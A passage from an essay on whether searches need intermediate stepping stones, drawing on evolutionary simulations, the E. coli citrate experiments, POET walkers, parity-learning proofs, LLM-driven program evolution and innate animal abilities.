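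Recorded human behaviour and text are channels of this kind. A page of instructions can carry far more information than a page's worth of rewards. However, Turing's limit applies only to how much information arrives, and the learner must still be able to use it.

### Learning within a lifetime

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates evolution on almost the same problem as the box with the lamp. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if every connection is right. Each of 20 genes makes one connection right (1), makes it wrong (0) or leaves it open (?). The organism tries to find the right settings for its open connections by guessing during its life.

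Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) give the settings in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*. The population had 1,000 organisms. At the start, half the genes were open, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. Each organism could make up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, and stopped if it found the answer.

An organism that succeeded with *n* guesses left had a fitness of 1 + 19*n*/1,000. One born with the answer scored 20, one that found it after 500 guesses scored 10.5, and one that never found it scored 1. Fitter organisms were more likely to become parents. Each child took its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after that. It inherited the open genes but nothing its parents had learned.

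A single wrong gene made success impossible. Each organism had a 0.75²⁰ chance of having no wrong genes, so about three of the first thousand would have had none. Each of those three would typically have had about 13 open connections and some 8,000 possible settings to guess among, so most of them would have failed too. On average, the first generation would contain 0.56 successful organisms. Without learning, and with right and wrong genes equally common, the average would be about 0.001.

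Learning also let selection favour organisms with partly correct genes. An organism with ten open connections needs about 1,024 guesses on average, while one with five needs 32. Organisms with more correct genes therefore succeeded sooner and left more children, even though a partly correct network was useless. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

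*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that in the simulation, the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, while about 45% of genes stay open. Hinton and Nowlan explained this by arguing that organisms can quickly guess the last few connections, so having them fixed at birth gives little advantage. That can't be the whole explanation, because 45% of the 20 connections is nine, and guessing nine correctly takes 512 tries on average. Some right genes may have been lost by chance early on, with no mutation to bring them back.

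Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning. They argued that even if an organism were born with the answer, mating would break up its combination of genes, so it would have fewer than one equally good child on average.

Santos and colleagues showed that this is wrong. A child that gets only its last gene from a random second parent has a 1/2 chance of keeping the full answer, a child that gets its last two genes from that parent has a 1/4 chance, and so on. Averaged over the 19 possible cutting points, the chance is about 1/19. An organism with a fitness of 20 has about 20 matings, so on average, slightly more than one of its children will have the answer. In 14 of their 100 simulation runs without learning, the answer took over the population within 150 generations. With about 10,000 organisms instead of 1,000, it did so in almost every run.

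They also calculated that a thousand organisms making up to a thousand guesses each can test about a million settings per generation, roughly the number of possible settings. Without learning, the correct setting spread through a population of 100,000 in about 28 generations on average, about as long as it took with learning. They estimated that adding one organism helped about as much as adding ten guesses.

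So learning was not a strictly necessary step in this problem, since a large enough population could find the answer without it. Learning still reduced the resources needed if a guess takes far fewer resources than producing an organism, which was part of Hinton and Nowlan's argument. But each organism had to be able to recognise the right answer when it found it, and the simulation gave organisms that ability from the start.

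Other organisms can also make a partial solution valuable. Houghton removed learning and put 1,024 organisms into random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the right version. The average number of right genes quickly rose from 6 to 16, then climbed slowly towards 20. Selection weakened because a group whose members average 16 right genes already succeeds about 97% of the time. This can work only where individuals with different parts of a solution can combine them, as Houghton notes, and animals cannot combine parts of an eye.

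### How long evolution has to wait

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how the time a population takes to discover a gene with a new function depends on the gene's length *L*. They distinguished polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of *L*, from exponential time, which is multiplied by a constant factor each time *L* grows by a fixed amount. Increasing *L* from 20 to 40 makes *L*³ eight times larger, but 2<sup>*L*</sup> about a million times larger.

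In their basic model, selection has no effect until the population reaches a target region, so the population drifts there through random mutations. The box shows why this can take so long. If 17 switches are right and three are wrong, a random flip has a 17 in 20 chance of making things worse. Random flipping tends to move the box towards having ten switches wrong, because far more settings have about half the switches wrong than have nearly all of them right. Someone who starts with one switch wrong has a 1 in 20 chance of fixing it on the first flip, but needs 1,048,575 random flips on average to get every switch right.

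DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from any given target in about three quarters of its positions. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the time needed to reach the target region grows exponentially with sequence length unless the region is wide enough to include sequences that differ this much from the target. Running many independent searches from far away does not help unless their number also grows exponentially.

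They found that evolution can avoid taking exponential time to reach a target if the search starts within a small, fixed number of mutations of it and something keeps producing that starting point. They suggest that gene duplication could do this by repeatedly copying an existing gene.

On the box, this means putting the switches back to the starting position after each failed attempt. If one switch is wrong, each attempt is a single flip with a 1 in 20 chance of success, so it takes 20 attempts on average rather than a million flips. If two are wrong, each attempt is two flips with a 1 in 200 chance of success, so it takes 200 attempts on average. *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length* (Pavlogiannis, 2014) gives the general result that about *L*^(*k*+1) restarts make success almost certain from *k* mutations away. For 20 switches with two wrong, that is 8,000 restarts.

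Pavlogiannis gives another way to reach polynomial time. If the sequence consists of many short pieces that evolve independently, and each piece stays fixed once it is right, the total wait is polynomial. This is like a counter that goes up each time a small group of switches is set correctly.

The biologist Claus Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, objects that the exponential wait follows from assuming a landscape with large flat areas, where there are no fitness differences for selection to act on. Landscapes with smooth slopes give much shorter times, and only evidence from real organisms can show which kind evolution faced. He also calls Chatterjee et al.'s solution close to a tautology, because it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds where conditions allow it to succeed.

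I think Wilke is right that we can't use the theorem to work out how long real genes took to evolve. But the need for restarts is not trivial, since without them someone only one switch away can still expect to need a million flips. An engineer who copies a working design can easily meet both conditions, because she starts near a useful result and can reload the original file after every failure. This helps only if what she wants is close to what she copied.

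### Functions that gradient training learns in steps

Gradient training, the usual way of training a neural network, works by calculating which way to adjust each of the network's numbers. It works only if the network's errors give some indication of that direction.

To see when they do, we can write each switch as +1 or −1. The learner now sees many random settings, each with an output, and has to work out the rule that produces the output rather than search for one setting. For example, the output might be *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, the product of three of the 20 switches. This product is +1 if an even number of the three are −1, and −1 otherwise. Rules of this kind are called parity functions.

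No single switch helps predict this output. Whether *x*₁ is +1 or −1, the output is +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Pairs don't help either, so the learner has to find the right three together, from 1,140 possible sets.

Now suppose the output is *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The output averages +1 when *x*₁ is +1 and −1 when *x*₁ is −1, so the learner can find *x*₁ by checking each switch alone. It can then look for a second switch whose product with *x*₁ predicts some of the rest of the output, and a third whose product with *x*₁*x*₂ predicts what remains. That takes at most 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 checks.

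Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, call a sum like this a staircase function. More generally, a function has the staircase property if, for every product of two or more inputs it contains, it also contains a term with exactly one of those inputs removed. The sizes of the terms must also stay within fixed limits. The function *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ does not qualify because it has no product of two inputs.

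They tested a larger version with 30 inputs, where the longest product used ten of them. The same five-layer network, with the same training settings, learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no useful progress on the ten-input product alone. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten inputs from 30, but a search that adds one input at a time needs at most 255 checks. Measurements during training showed that the network learned the shorter products before the longer ones.

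Gradient training can learn a product of only three inputs without much difficulty. Abbe and colleagues note that such products can be learned efficiently if their length stays fixed, but become hard to learn when the length grows with the size of the problem. Their proof that staircase functions can be learned in polynomial time is for a special kind of network, trained one layer at a time on random inputs. Their experiments suggest that more standard networks can learn these functions too.

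The shorter products are stepping stones in this experiment, because the same network failed when they were missing from the target. They are also components if the trained network calculates the longer products from them.

### Supplying the missing steps

A teacher can also supply the intermediate steps without changing the task. In one hard problem, a learner must find the product of ten of 30 inputs without being told which ten. For each example, the teacher gives the final answer and the running products, first of two of the ten inputs, then of three, and so on.

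The learner can find the first pair by checking at most 435 possibilities. Each later step multiplies the previous result by one new input, which the learner has to find among those not yet used. The whole chain takes at most 631 checks, compared with about 30 million possibilities when the learner sees only the final answer.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that intermediate answers can make parity learnable. Their proof also covers other tasks that split into a manageable number of simple steps, each depending on only a few earlier results.

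*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends this to a simplified transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Chain of thought means writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. When training includes the correct intermediate results, the model can learn parity in a single update. The paper also proves that learning can be efficient when the model must generate its own steps, if training includes a way to check them.

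In the first case, someone has to know the correct steps beforehand. Worked solutions written by people can provide these steps, so the learner doesn't have to find them, but people had to find them first. Reasoning models trained by reward have to produce useful steps themselves.

### A stepping stone for which search?

One search may easily find a function that another fails to find. Parity, for example, is easy to learn without intermediate rewards if the examples contain no errors. If +1 is written as 0 and −1 as 1, each example becomes a simple equation about which inputs matter. With 30 inputs, a little over 30 random examples are usually enough to solve the equations by ordinary algebra.

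Abbe and colleagues suggest a similar contrast for staircase functions with the lower steps missing. If the top step uses every input, an algorithm can start there and work down, removing one input at a time. They conjecture that gradient training on the networks they study cannot learn such functions efficiently when many steps are missing at the bottom and many remain above.

Whether a search needs a stepping stone depends on its method and its feedback. When a method needs one, running it faster may not make up for the missing step. At a million guesses a second, the lamp problem takes about a second on average with 20 switches, but more than 36,000 years with 60.

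The proofs require knowing the exact target function, and most of them assume random inputs. Real sentences and scenes are far from random, and nobody can write down the function a person computes when reasoning. So we can't use the theorems to determine whether reasoning is more like a staircase or a single product, or whether sight and movement are among its steps.

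## Experiments that evolve organisms, programs and robots

Experiments with evolving populations can use problems less artificial than a box of switches to test whether a search needs intermediate steps. Researchers can run a population many times from the same start, change what they reward, and go back to stored ancestors to find out which steps mattered.

### Programs that copy themselves

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes the evolution of digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves. The organisms lived in a software world called Avida, where each program is a loop of instructions of 26 possible kinds. Every population began with 3,600 copies of one hand-written ancestor, which had 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing, which left plenty of room for mutations.

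An organism copies its program one instruction at a time, and the system introduces random errors. Each instruction has a 0.25% chance of changing into a different one. Each new program also has a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. At those rates, about four in five of the ancestor's copies are exact. The offspring is placed on a grid, in its parent's square or one next to it, and replaces any organism already there. Programs that copy themselves faster therefore leave more descendants. Each run lasted about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

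Running an instruction uses one unit of energy. An organism can gain extra energy by reading in two 32-digit strings of zeros and ones and putting out the correct answer to a logic function. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, does logic. It gives 0 where both strings have a 1, and 1 everywhere else, so 1100 and 1010 produce 0111. The hardest function, EQU (for "equals"), gives 1 wherever the two strings agree, so the same strings produce 1001.

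A program can build EQU from nand, but it must use nand at least five times and move the results correctly between uses. The shortest EQU program the team could write had 19 instructions. An organism earned nothing for an answer with even one wrong digit, and it could earn each reward only once in its life.

| Fewest nand operations needed | Functions | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
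| 2 | AND, OR-NOT | 4 |
| 3 | OR, AND-NOT | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

When the team rewarded all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When it rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did.

The second group failed even though its populations tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million in the first group. They tested more because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions. As with the box of switches, extra trials did not make up for the missing feedback.

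### No single function was essential

Lenski and colleagues then withdrew the rewards for the simpler functions one or two at a time. They ran ten populations under each of the 36 possible conditions, eight with one function unrewarded and 28 with two. At least one of the ten populations evolved EQU under each condition. In total, 124 of the 360 populations (34%) evolved it, compared with 46% when every function was rewarded. That difference could be due to chance, but with only 50 populations in the comparison group, it could also be a real but modest effect.

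So this search needed rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one. The experiment didn't test withdrawing three to seven of the eight rewards, so it doesn't show how many a population could lose before EQU became unlikely.

A function can still appear as a side effect of something else after its reward is withdrawn. To check which functions were present, the team looked at the immediate parent of the first organism to perform EQU in each of the 23 successful populations. These parents performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, usually seven, and each function was missing from at least one parent. This is good evidence that no particular simpler function has to be present just before EQU appears. It is weaker evidence about earlier ancestors, because a parent may have lost a function that they had.

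The result only partly supports the view that every search must pass through the same stages. Every successful population had several simpler functions before it had EQU, but the routes were very different, taking between 51 and 721 mutational steps from the ancestor. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough.

### Harmful mutations that turned out to be useful

Because the software recorded every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace a complete line of descent. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it.

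One of the harmful mutations came immediately before EQU appeared. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting program, but one of them produced an offspring that had a further mutation and could perform EQU. When the team reversed the harmful mutation in this offspring, it could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation was part of what had made EQU possible.

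The exchange was worthwhile because the organism ended up with four times its grandparent's energy. Losing NAND halved the energy, and the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed AND, which divided the energy by four, but EQU multiplied it by 32.

In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful. In three of those five, reversing the harmful mutation destroyed EQU. A search that immediately discarded every candidate worse than its parent would have missed these three routes, although it might have found others.

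### Reusing parts without keeping the skill

The first organism to perform EQU in this population had 60 instructions. The team disabled them one at a time and found that EQU needed 35. Of these, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so EQU reused working parts of earlier abilities.

But the organism had lost two of those abilities, NAND and AND, along the way. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one function that the parent had performed. An ability can therefore help a later one evolve, and even supply parts for it, without surviving as an ability in the finished organism. If an intelligent system lacks an earlier skill, that doesn't show the skill was unnecessary to the search.

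A critic could object that the researchers biased the experiment by choosing a target that can be built out of simpler, useful functions. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires complex features to be built this way. That is a fair defence of Darwin, but because they chose such a target, the experiment can't show whether language or reasoning can also be built out of simpler, useful functions.

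The team wrote a 19-instruction program for EQU by hand. So a population that changed at random needed rewards for simpler functions to reach EQU in the time it had, but a programmer did not.

### Bacteria that evolved to use citrate

In 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory started a similar test with twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, the laboratory moves one hundredth of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose. Every 500 generations, it freezes a sample from which it can later restart evolution.

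The liquid also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. It has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is active only without oxygen. After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, one of the twelve populations contained cells that could use citrate. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traced the change to a duplicated stretch of DNA, which put a copy of *citT* next to a switch that works with oxygen present.

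At first the cells could use only a little of the citrate. The protein pushes out a molecule of succinate for every molecule of citrate it brings in, so the cell gains six carbon atoms and loses four. A later mutation switched on another gene, *dctA*, whose protein brings the succinate back in. By 33,000 generations, cells with both changes made up most of the population.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted evolution from frozen ancestors to find out whether this depended on the population's history, in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*. According to the summary in Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, citrate use rarely evolved again, even after months. It evolved more often from later ancestors, and never from ancestors from before generation 20,000. Lenski's group concluded that earlier mutations had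 made the change more likely.

*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* notes that bacteria can use citrate fully without those earlier mutations if they are engineered with the *citT* duplication and the *dctA* mutation. An engineer who knows this can make just those two changes, but the evolving population apparently could not reach them without other mutations first.

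### The dispute over direct selection

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) challenged this conclusion in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* by growing the bacteria under different conditions. In some flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, the bacteria also had a little glucose or glycerol, but the researchers waited a week between transfers instead of a day. Cells that could use citrate then had days to grow while the others starved.

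The team obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within as few as 12 generations. Generation counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because starving cells hardly divide, but the difference in calendar time is also very large. Within nine weeks, citrate use evolved in 15 of 16 flasks of K-12, a common laboratory strain. It also evolved in 6 of 12 flasks of the strain with which Lenski had started. The team sequenced the genomes of four mutants and found the same kind of changes as in Lenski's population, with extra copies of *citT* and, in the stronger mutants, a new switch for it.

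Van Hofwegen and colleagues give several reasons why Lenski's bacteria took so long. Maintaining extra copies of a gene burdens the cell, and the copies help only during the few hours after the glucose runs out. The daily transfer then dilutes the partly adapted cells and puts them back in competition for glucose. Lenski's strain also has a defect that keeps *dctA* switched off, so it needs an additional mutation that K-12 does not.

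In the direct-selection experiments, the mutants from Lenski's strain could use citrate only weakly, and the team did not run the experiment long enough to see whether stronger ones would appear. The team predicted that they would, because a K-12 strain without the *dctA* gene had evolved citrate use after 134 days.

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (LTEE is Lenski's long-term experiment and Cit+ refers to citrate use), Minnich and Hovde (2025) still hold that history was not responsible. They estimate the chance of getting both the *citT* change and the *dctA* mutation at about one in 10¹⁴. Lenski's experiment had produced roughly 10¹⁴ cells by then, so on their account the wait was about as long as expected by chance. They think all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if Lenski had started with K-12. However,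 their calculation treats the two changes as a single event, while in Lenski's population weak citrate use came first and lasted for over a thousand generations before the strong version took over.

Leon and colleagues tested the role of history more directly by inserting an active copy of *citT* into bacteria from different points in the population's past. The insertion raised fitness by about 1% in the original ancestor, which is near the limit of what their test could detect, and by 2.4% in the strain where citrate use evolved. But it was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains from the same population, and lowered fitness by more than 20% in five of those 11.

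They argue that the first step was probably possible from the beginning, but cells that took it lost out to cells with larger improvements in using glucose. Some of those improvements then made the citrate mutation harmful. Weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve only after further mutations had removed the harm and adaptation to glucose had slowed. The later paper *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* gives a somewhat different history, in which the bacteria first adapted to feeding on acetate released by other cells, and this made access to citrate, previously harmful, slightly beneficial.

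The disagreement is partly about the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that people use it both for an unlikely event and for an event that depends on an earlier one. Minnich and Hovde have shown that citrate use is not inherently unlikely and does not require a long series of earlier mutations when selection for it is strong. Lenski's side has good evidence that earlier mutations changed the odds under daily transfers. They can both be right, because an earlier mutation can help citrate use evolve under one feeding schedule and be unnecessary under another.

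Copying an evolved part into another organism saves the search that produced it only if the rest of the organism can use it. Van Hofwegen and colleagues used a virus to carry the *citT* change from an evolved mutant into ordinary K-12, and after four days the culture was growing on citrate. But when Leon and colleagues copied much the same change into close relatives of the strain that evolved it, nearly half of those relatives were worse off.

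### Walkers and obstacle courses that evolve together

In both experiments, people had decided what the environment would reward. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the environments evolve as well. Their program breeds obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, and at the same time trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. A small neural network controls each walker.

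POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

- It makes altered copies of courses that a walker can already cross, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
- It trains each walker on its own course. To do this it scores 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts the network towards the alterations that did well.
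- It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's own walker if a visitor does better.

A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

As a first control, the team used the same method to train new walkers from scratch directly on each of five courses that POET had created and solved. They made five attempts at each course, and the best score across all the courses was 39.6. The walkers had learned to go forward and then stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle, which kept their points and avoided the penalty for falling.

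Unlike the populations that could get energy only from EQU, these walkers had plenty of intermediate reward, but that reward led them to a local optimum.

The second control was a curriculum in which a walker began on flat ground, and each time it did well enough, the obstacles grew a little towards those of the target course. This method often succeeded on the easiest group of targets but fell well short on the harder ones. The hardest group had gaps at least twice as wide as those of a standard test course, and ground at least four and a half times as rough.

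Wang and colleagues gave this control as many training steps as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors. This is a reasonable way to compare single paths, but it leaves out the steps POET used on branches that did not lead to the target. Each full run kept up to 20 courses going and took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The team also chose the targets from the courses that POET had solved, so the comparison doesn't show that POET would reach a course specified in advance. Wang and colleagues say that POET can't guarantee this.

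Without moving walkers between courses, POET solved none of the hardest ones. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

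Here the harder course provided a stepping stone to a better gait on the easier one. A curriculum that runs only from easy to hard would have missed it, because it would have moved on from flat ground once the walker could cross it kneeling. This weakens the claim that a search has to master each stage before starting the next.

None of the controls had a skilled walker to imitate. The experiment therefore shows what this training method can find by itself, but it does not show how many of the intermediate courses a learner could skip if it had good examples.

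### Creatures with a human-written syllabus

In *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013) had a person choose the intermediate tasks for creatures whose bodies and brains both evolve in a physics simulation. Earlier creatures of this kind could follow a light, but in nearly twenty years nobody had clearly evolved more complex behaviour in them.

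Their syllabus had ten tasks, in order: move forward, turn left, turn right, turn towards a light, move to the light, strike the ground, attack the light, turn away from it, retreat from it, and choose between attack and retreat. After each task, the program locked the part of the brain that performed the skill, so that later evolution couldn't damage it, and added a single control to switch the whole skill on or off. A creature learning to turn towards a light could then use "turn left" and "turn right" almost as if they were muscles. When two skills conflicted, the more active one suppressed the other.

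The creature completed all ten tasks. The first five roughly matched what earlier creatures could do, and the other five about doubled the number of distinct behaviours.

The researchers contributed more than the list. For the last task, the creature had to attack a harmless target and flee from a dangerous one. Evolution kept producing creatures that reacted the same way to both, because they scored well on one of the two. The researchers changed the score to depend mostly on whichever reaction was worse, so that a creature could do well only by telling the targets apart. If *f*₊ is the average of a creature's better scores, *f*₋ the average of its worse ones and *n* the number of directions tested, its fitness was (*f*₊ + 2*n* *f*₋)/(2*n* + 1).

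Lessin and colleagues say that progress without a syllabus would be unlikely, but they report no run without one, so their result shows that a syllabus can be enough, not that it is necessary. The lower skills are components of the higher ones partly because the designers arranged it that way.

The curriculum that failed in the POET experiment only made the same obstacles gradually larger, so its failure does not count against syllabuses of this kind. Lessin and colleagues split a task into different skills, using their own understanding of how the skills fit together, and protected each skill after it evolved. The POET control had no such help. The human designers saved the search from having to discover useful intermediate tasks, but the creatures still had to evolve each skill by trial and error.

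### The same picture from two different networks

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that a shortcut might reproduce the behaviour that a long search found and still miss something about how it works. Clune, Lehman and Stanley had also worked on POET.

Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked an appealing image from a small set, and the site produced mutated versions to choose from. Other visitors could carry on from any published image. A small neural network generated each image by taking the position of each point and giving its colour. Mutations could change the network's connections and add new parts. Over many generations, this produced recognisable pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple, although nobody had set out to make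 them.

Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary gradient training to make other networks produce the same pictures. The copies looked almost identical to the originals, but the networks were very different inside. In the evolved skull network, changing a single connection could open and close the mouth or make an eye wink while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways unrelated to the parts of a face.

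They call the second kind of organisation "fractured" and "entangled". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, separately in different places. It is entangled because features that should be independent change together. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, and that it could make them worse at generalising, being creative and learning new things.

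If this is right, a machine trained to reproduce recorded behaviour could do so accurately and still be a poor starting point for further search. Small changes to an evolved network with a separate control for the mouth can produce many other faces, but small changes to the trained copy can't.

The evidence is far too limited to establish this for large models. Each network produced one picture, and representing symmetry as a general rule does little to help a network match a single picture. It may help much more when a model is trained on millions of varied examples. The comparison also changed several things at once. Picbreeder had no fixed target, its networks started simple and grew, and people chose the parents by eye. Any of these could have produced the tidier organisation, so the result doesn't show that open-ended search was the cause.

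### Letting a language model propose the changes

Turing hoped that an experimenter could improve on random mutation by working out what to change. Several recent systems use a language model for this.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. A user provides a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and shows them, with their scores, to a language model. The model suggests an edit, and the system tests the edited program and adds promising programs to the database. One of the programs it evolved found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied twice.

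A random change to a program usually breaks it. A model trained on a great deal of human code rarely wastes trials on changes that make no sense, and it can suggest techniques that programmers already use elsewhere. It can also change many lines together, which helps in cases like the harmful mutation before EQU, where two changes are useful only in combination. Random mutation had to produce the harmful change first, and the organism had to survive long enough for the second to appear. A model that can predict what both changes do can propose them in one edit.

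Even with the model's knowledge, AlphaEvolve has to run each program to find out whether it is good, so it works only on problems where a computer can score the answer.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, testing it on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Results were worse with only a small language model, which suggests that a more capable source of changes reduces the number of trials needed. They were also worse when the system kept giving the model the original program instead of building on earlier improvements, so the model could not find the best answer directly from its starting point, even with many attempts. This comparison shows the value of accumulating improvements, but not whether the database needs to contain weaker programs as well as the best one.

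*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, comes closer to testing this. It describes a program that uses a language model to write software and also rewrites its own code. The program changes the instructions and tools around the language model, such as the way it edits files or checks several possible solutions, but not the model itself. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and versions that still work join an archive. The system chooses parents from the whole archive, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the score rose from 20% to 50%.

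Some ancestors of the best version scored worse than their parents. These drops resemble the harmful steps on the way to EQU, but nobody reversed the changes behind them to see whether the best version depended on those changes.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without an archive, so that it always modified its latest version, and it did much worse. But removing the archive took away both its ability to return to a weaker version that might lead somewhere better and its ability to undo a bad edit. An edit that damages the program's ability to edit code is especially serious, because the damaged program has to make the next change. Comparing the full archive with a system that always returned to its best version so far would better measure what the weaker versions contribute, because both systems could undo bad edits.

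## What animals inherit, and attempts to copy it into machines

A zebra foal can run within an hour or so of birth. Its legs and the nerves that control them took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to evolve, and the foal inherits the results without repeating the trials.

Many other animals start life with skills. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, mentions spiders that can hunt from birth and squirrels that jump from tree to tree within months. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea. Researchers can separate inheritance from teaching by having animals of one species raise the young of another. Zador cites experiments that did this with mothers from closely related species of deer mice, which dig very different burrows. The young still dug burrows like those of their biological parents.

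Zador explains the advantage of inherited ability with two imaginary species. One performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they are otherwise alike, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the first month and they can breed sooner.

But genes can't supply details that change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. Young rats inherit the ability to map space in their brains. They form a map the first time they explore outside the nest, and learn a new one in each new place.

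### Why embryos do not replay evolution

In 1866 the German biologist Ernst Haeckel proposed that an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors in the order in which they evolved. If he had been right, even an embryo, which inherits the results of evolution, would still repeat its stages, only faster. That would support the view that every search has to go through the same stages.

His supporters pointed to a row of arches in the neck of the human embryo. Similar arches in a fish embryo grow into supports for the gills. But a human embryo never has working gills, and its arches grow into parts of the jaw, ear and throat. The human arches resemble those of a fish embryo, not those of an adult fish. In 1828, Karl Ernst von Baer had made the same point about embryos in general.

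Mutations can change or remove any stage of development. This contradicts Haeckel's theory, which required evolution to add new features at the end of development and squeeze the older stages into less time. The coquí, a Puerto Rican frog, hatches as a tiny frog, although its ancestors had swimming tadpoles. The axolotl, a salamander, skips the last stage instead and breeds while it still has its larval gills.

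Embryos keep some old structures because later steps in development depend on them. Early relatives of the vertebrates had a stiff rod, the notochord, along their backs, and human embryos still grow one. It gives off chemical signals that help to organise the spinal cord, then mostly disappears. The notochord is much like a stepping stone, since the spinal cord needs it to develop normally but doesn't use it afterwards.

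Development also reuses genes. In *Induction of ectopic eyes by targeted expression of the eyeless gene in Drosophila*, Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995) activated a mouse gene for eye development in parts of fruit flies where eyes don't normally grow. The flies grew extra eyes there, but these were fly eyes, because the mouse gene only started the process and the fly's own genes controlled the later steps.

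Biologists call this arrangement "weak linkage": a simple signal triggers a process without specifying its details. Evolution can then reuse an old process in a new place without redesigning it. In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) argue that AI designers should borrow such principles, partly because training an ordinary neural network on a new task tends to destroy what it learned before.

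### A genome too small to list the brain's connections

Zador's main argument concerns how much an animal can inherit. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

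That is about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold, even if the genome did nothing else. (Zador gives the gap as at least six orders of magnitude, slightly more than his numbers support.)

The problem does not arise for a very small brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table showing which pairs of neurons connect would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 2 × 10⁸ bits.

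Larger brains have to grow from rules. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Neurons also carry chemical markers on their surfaces, so a rule can connect all cells of one type to all cells of another.

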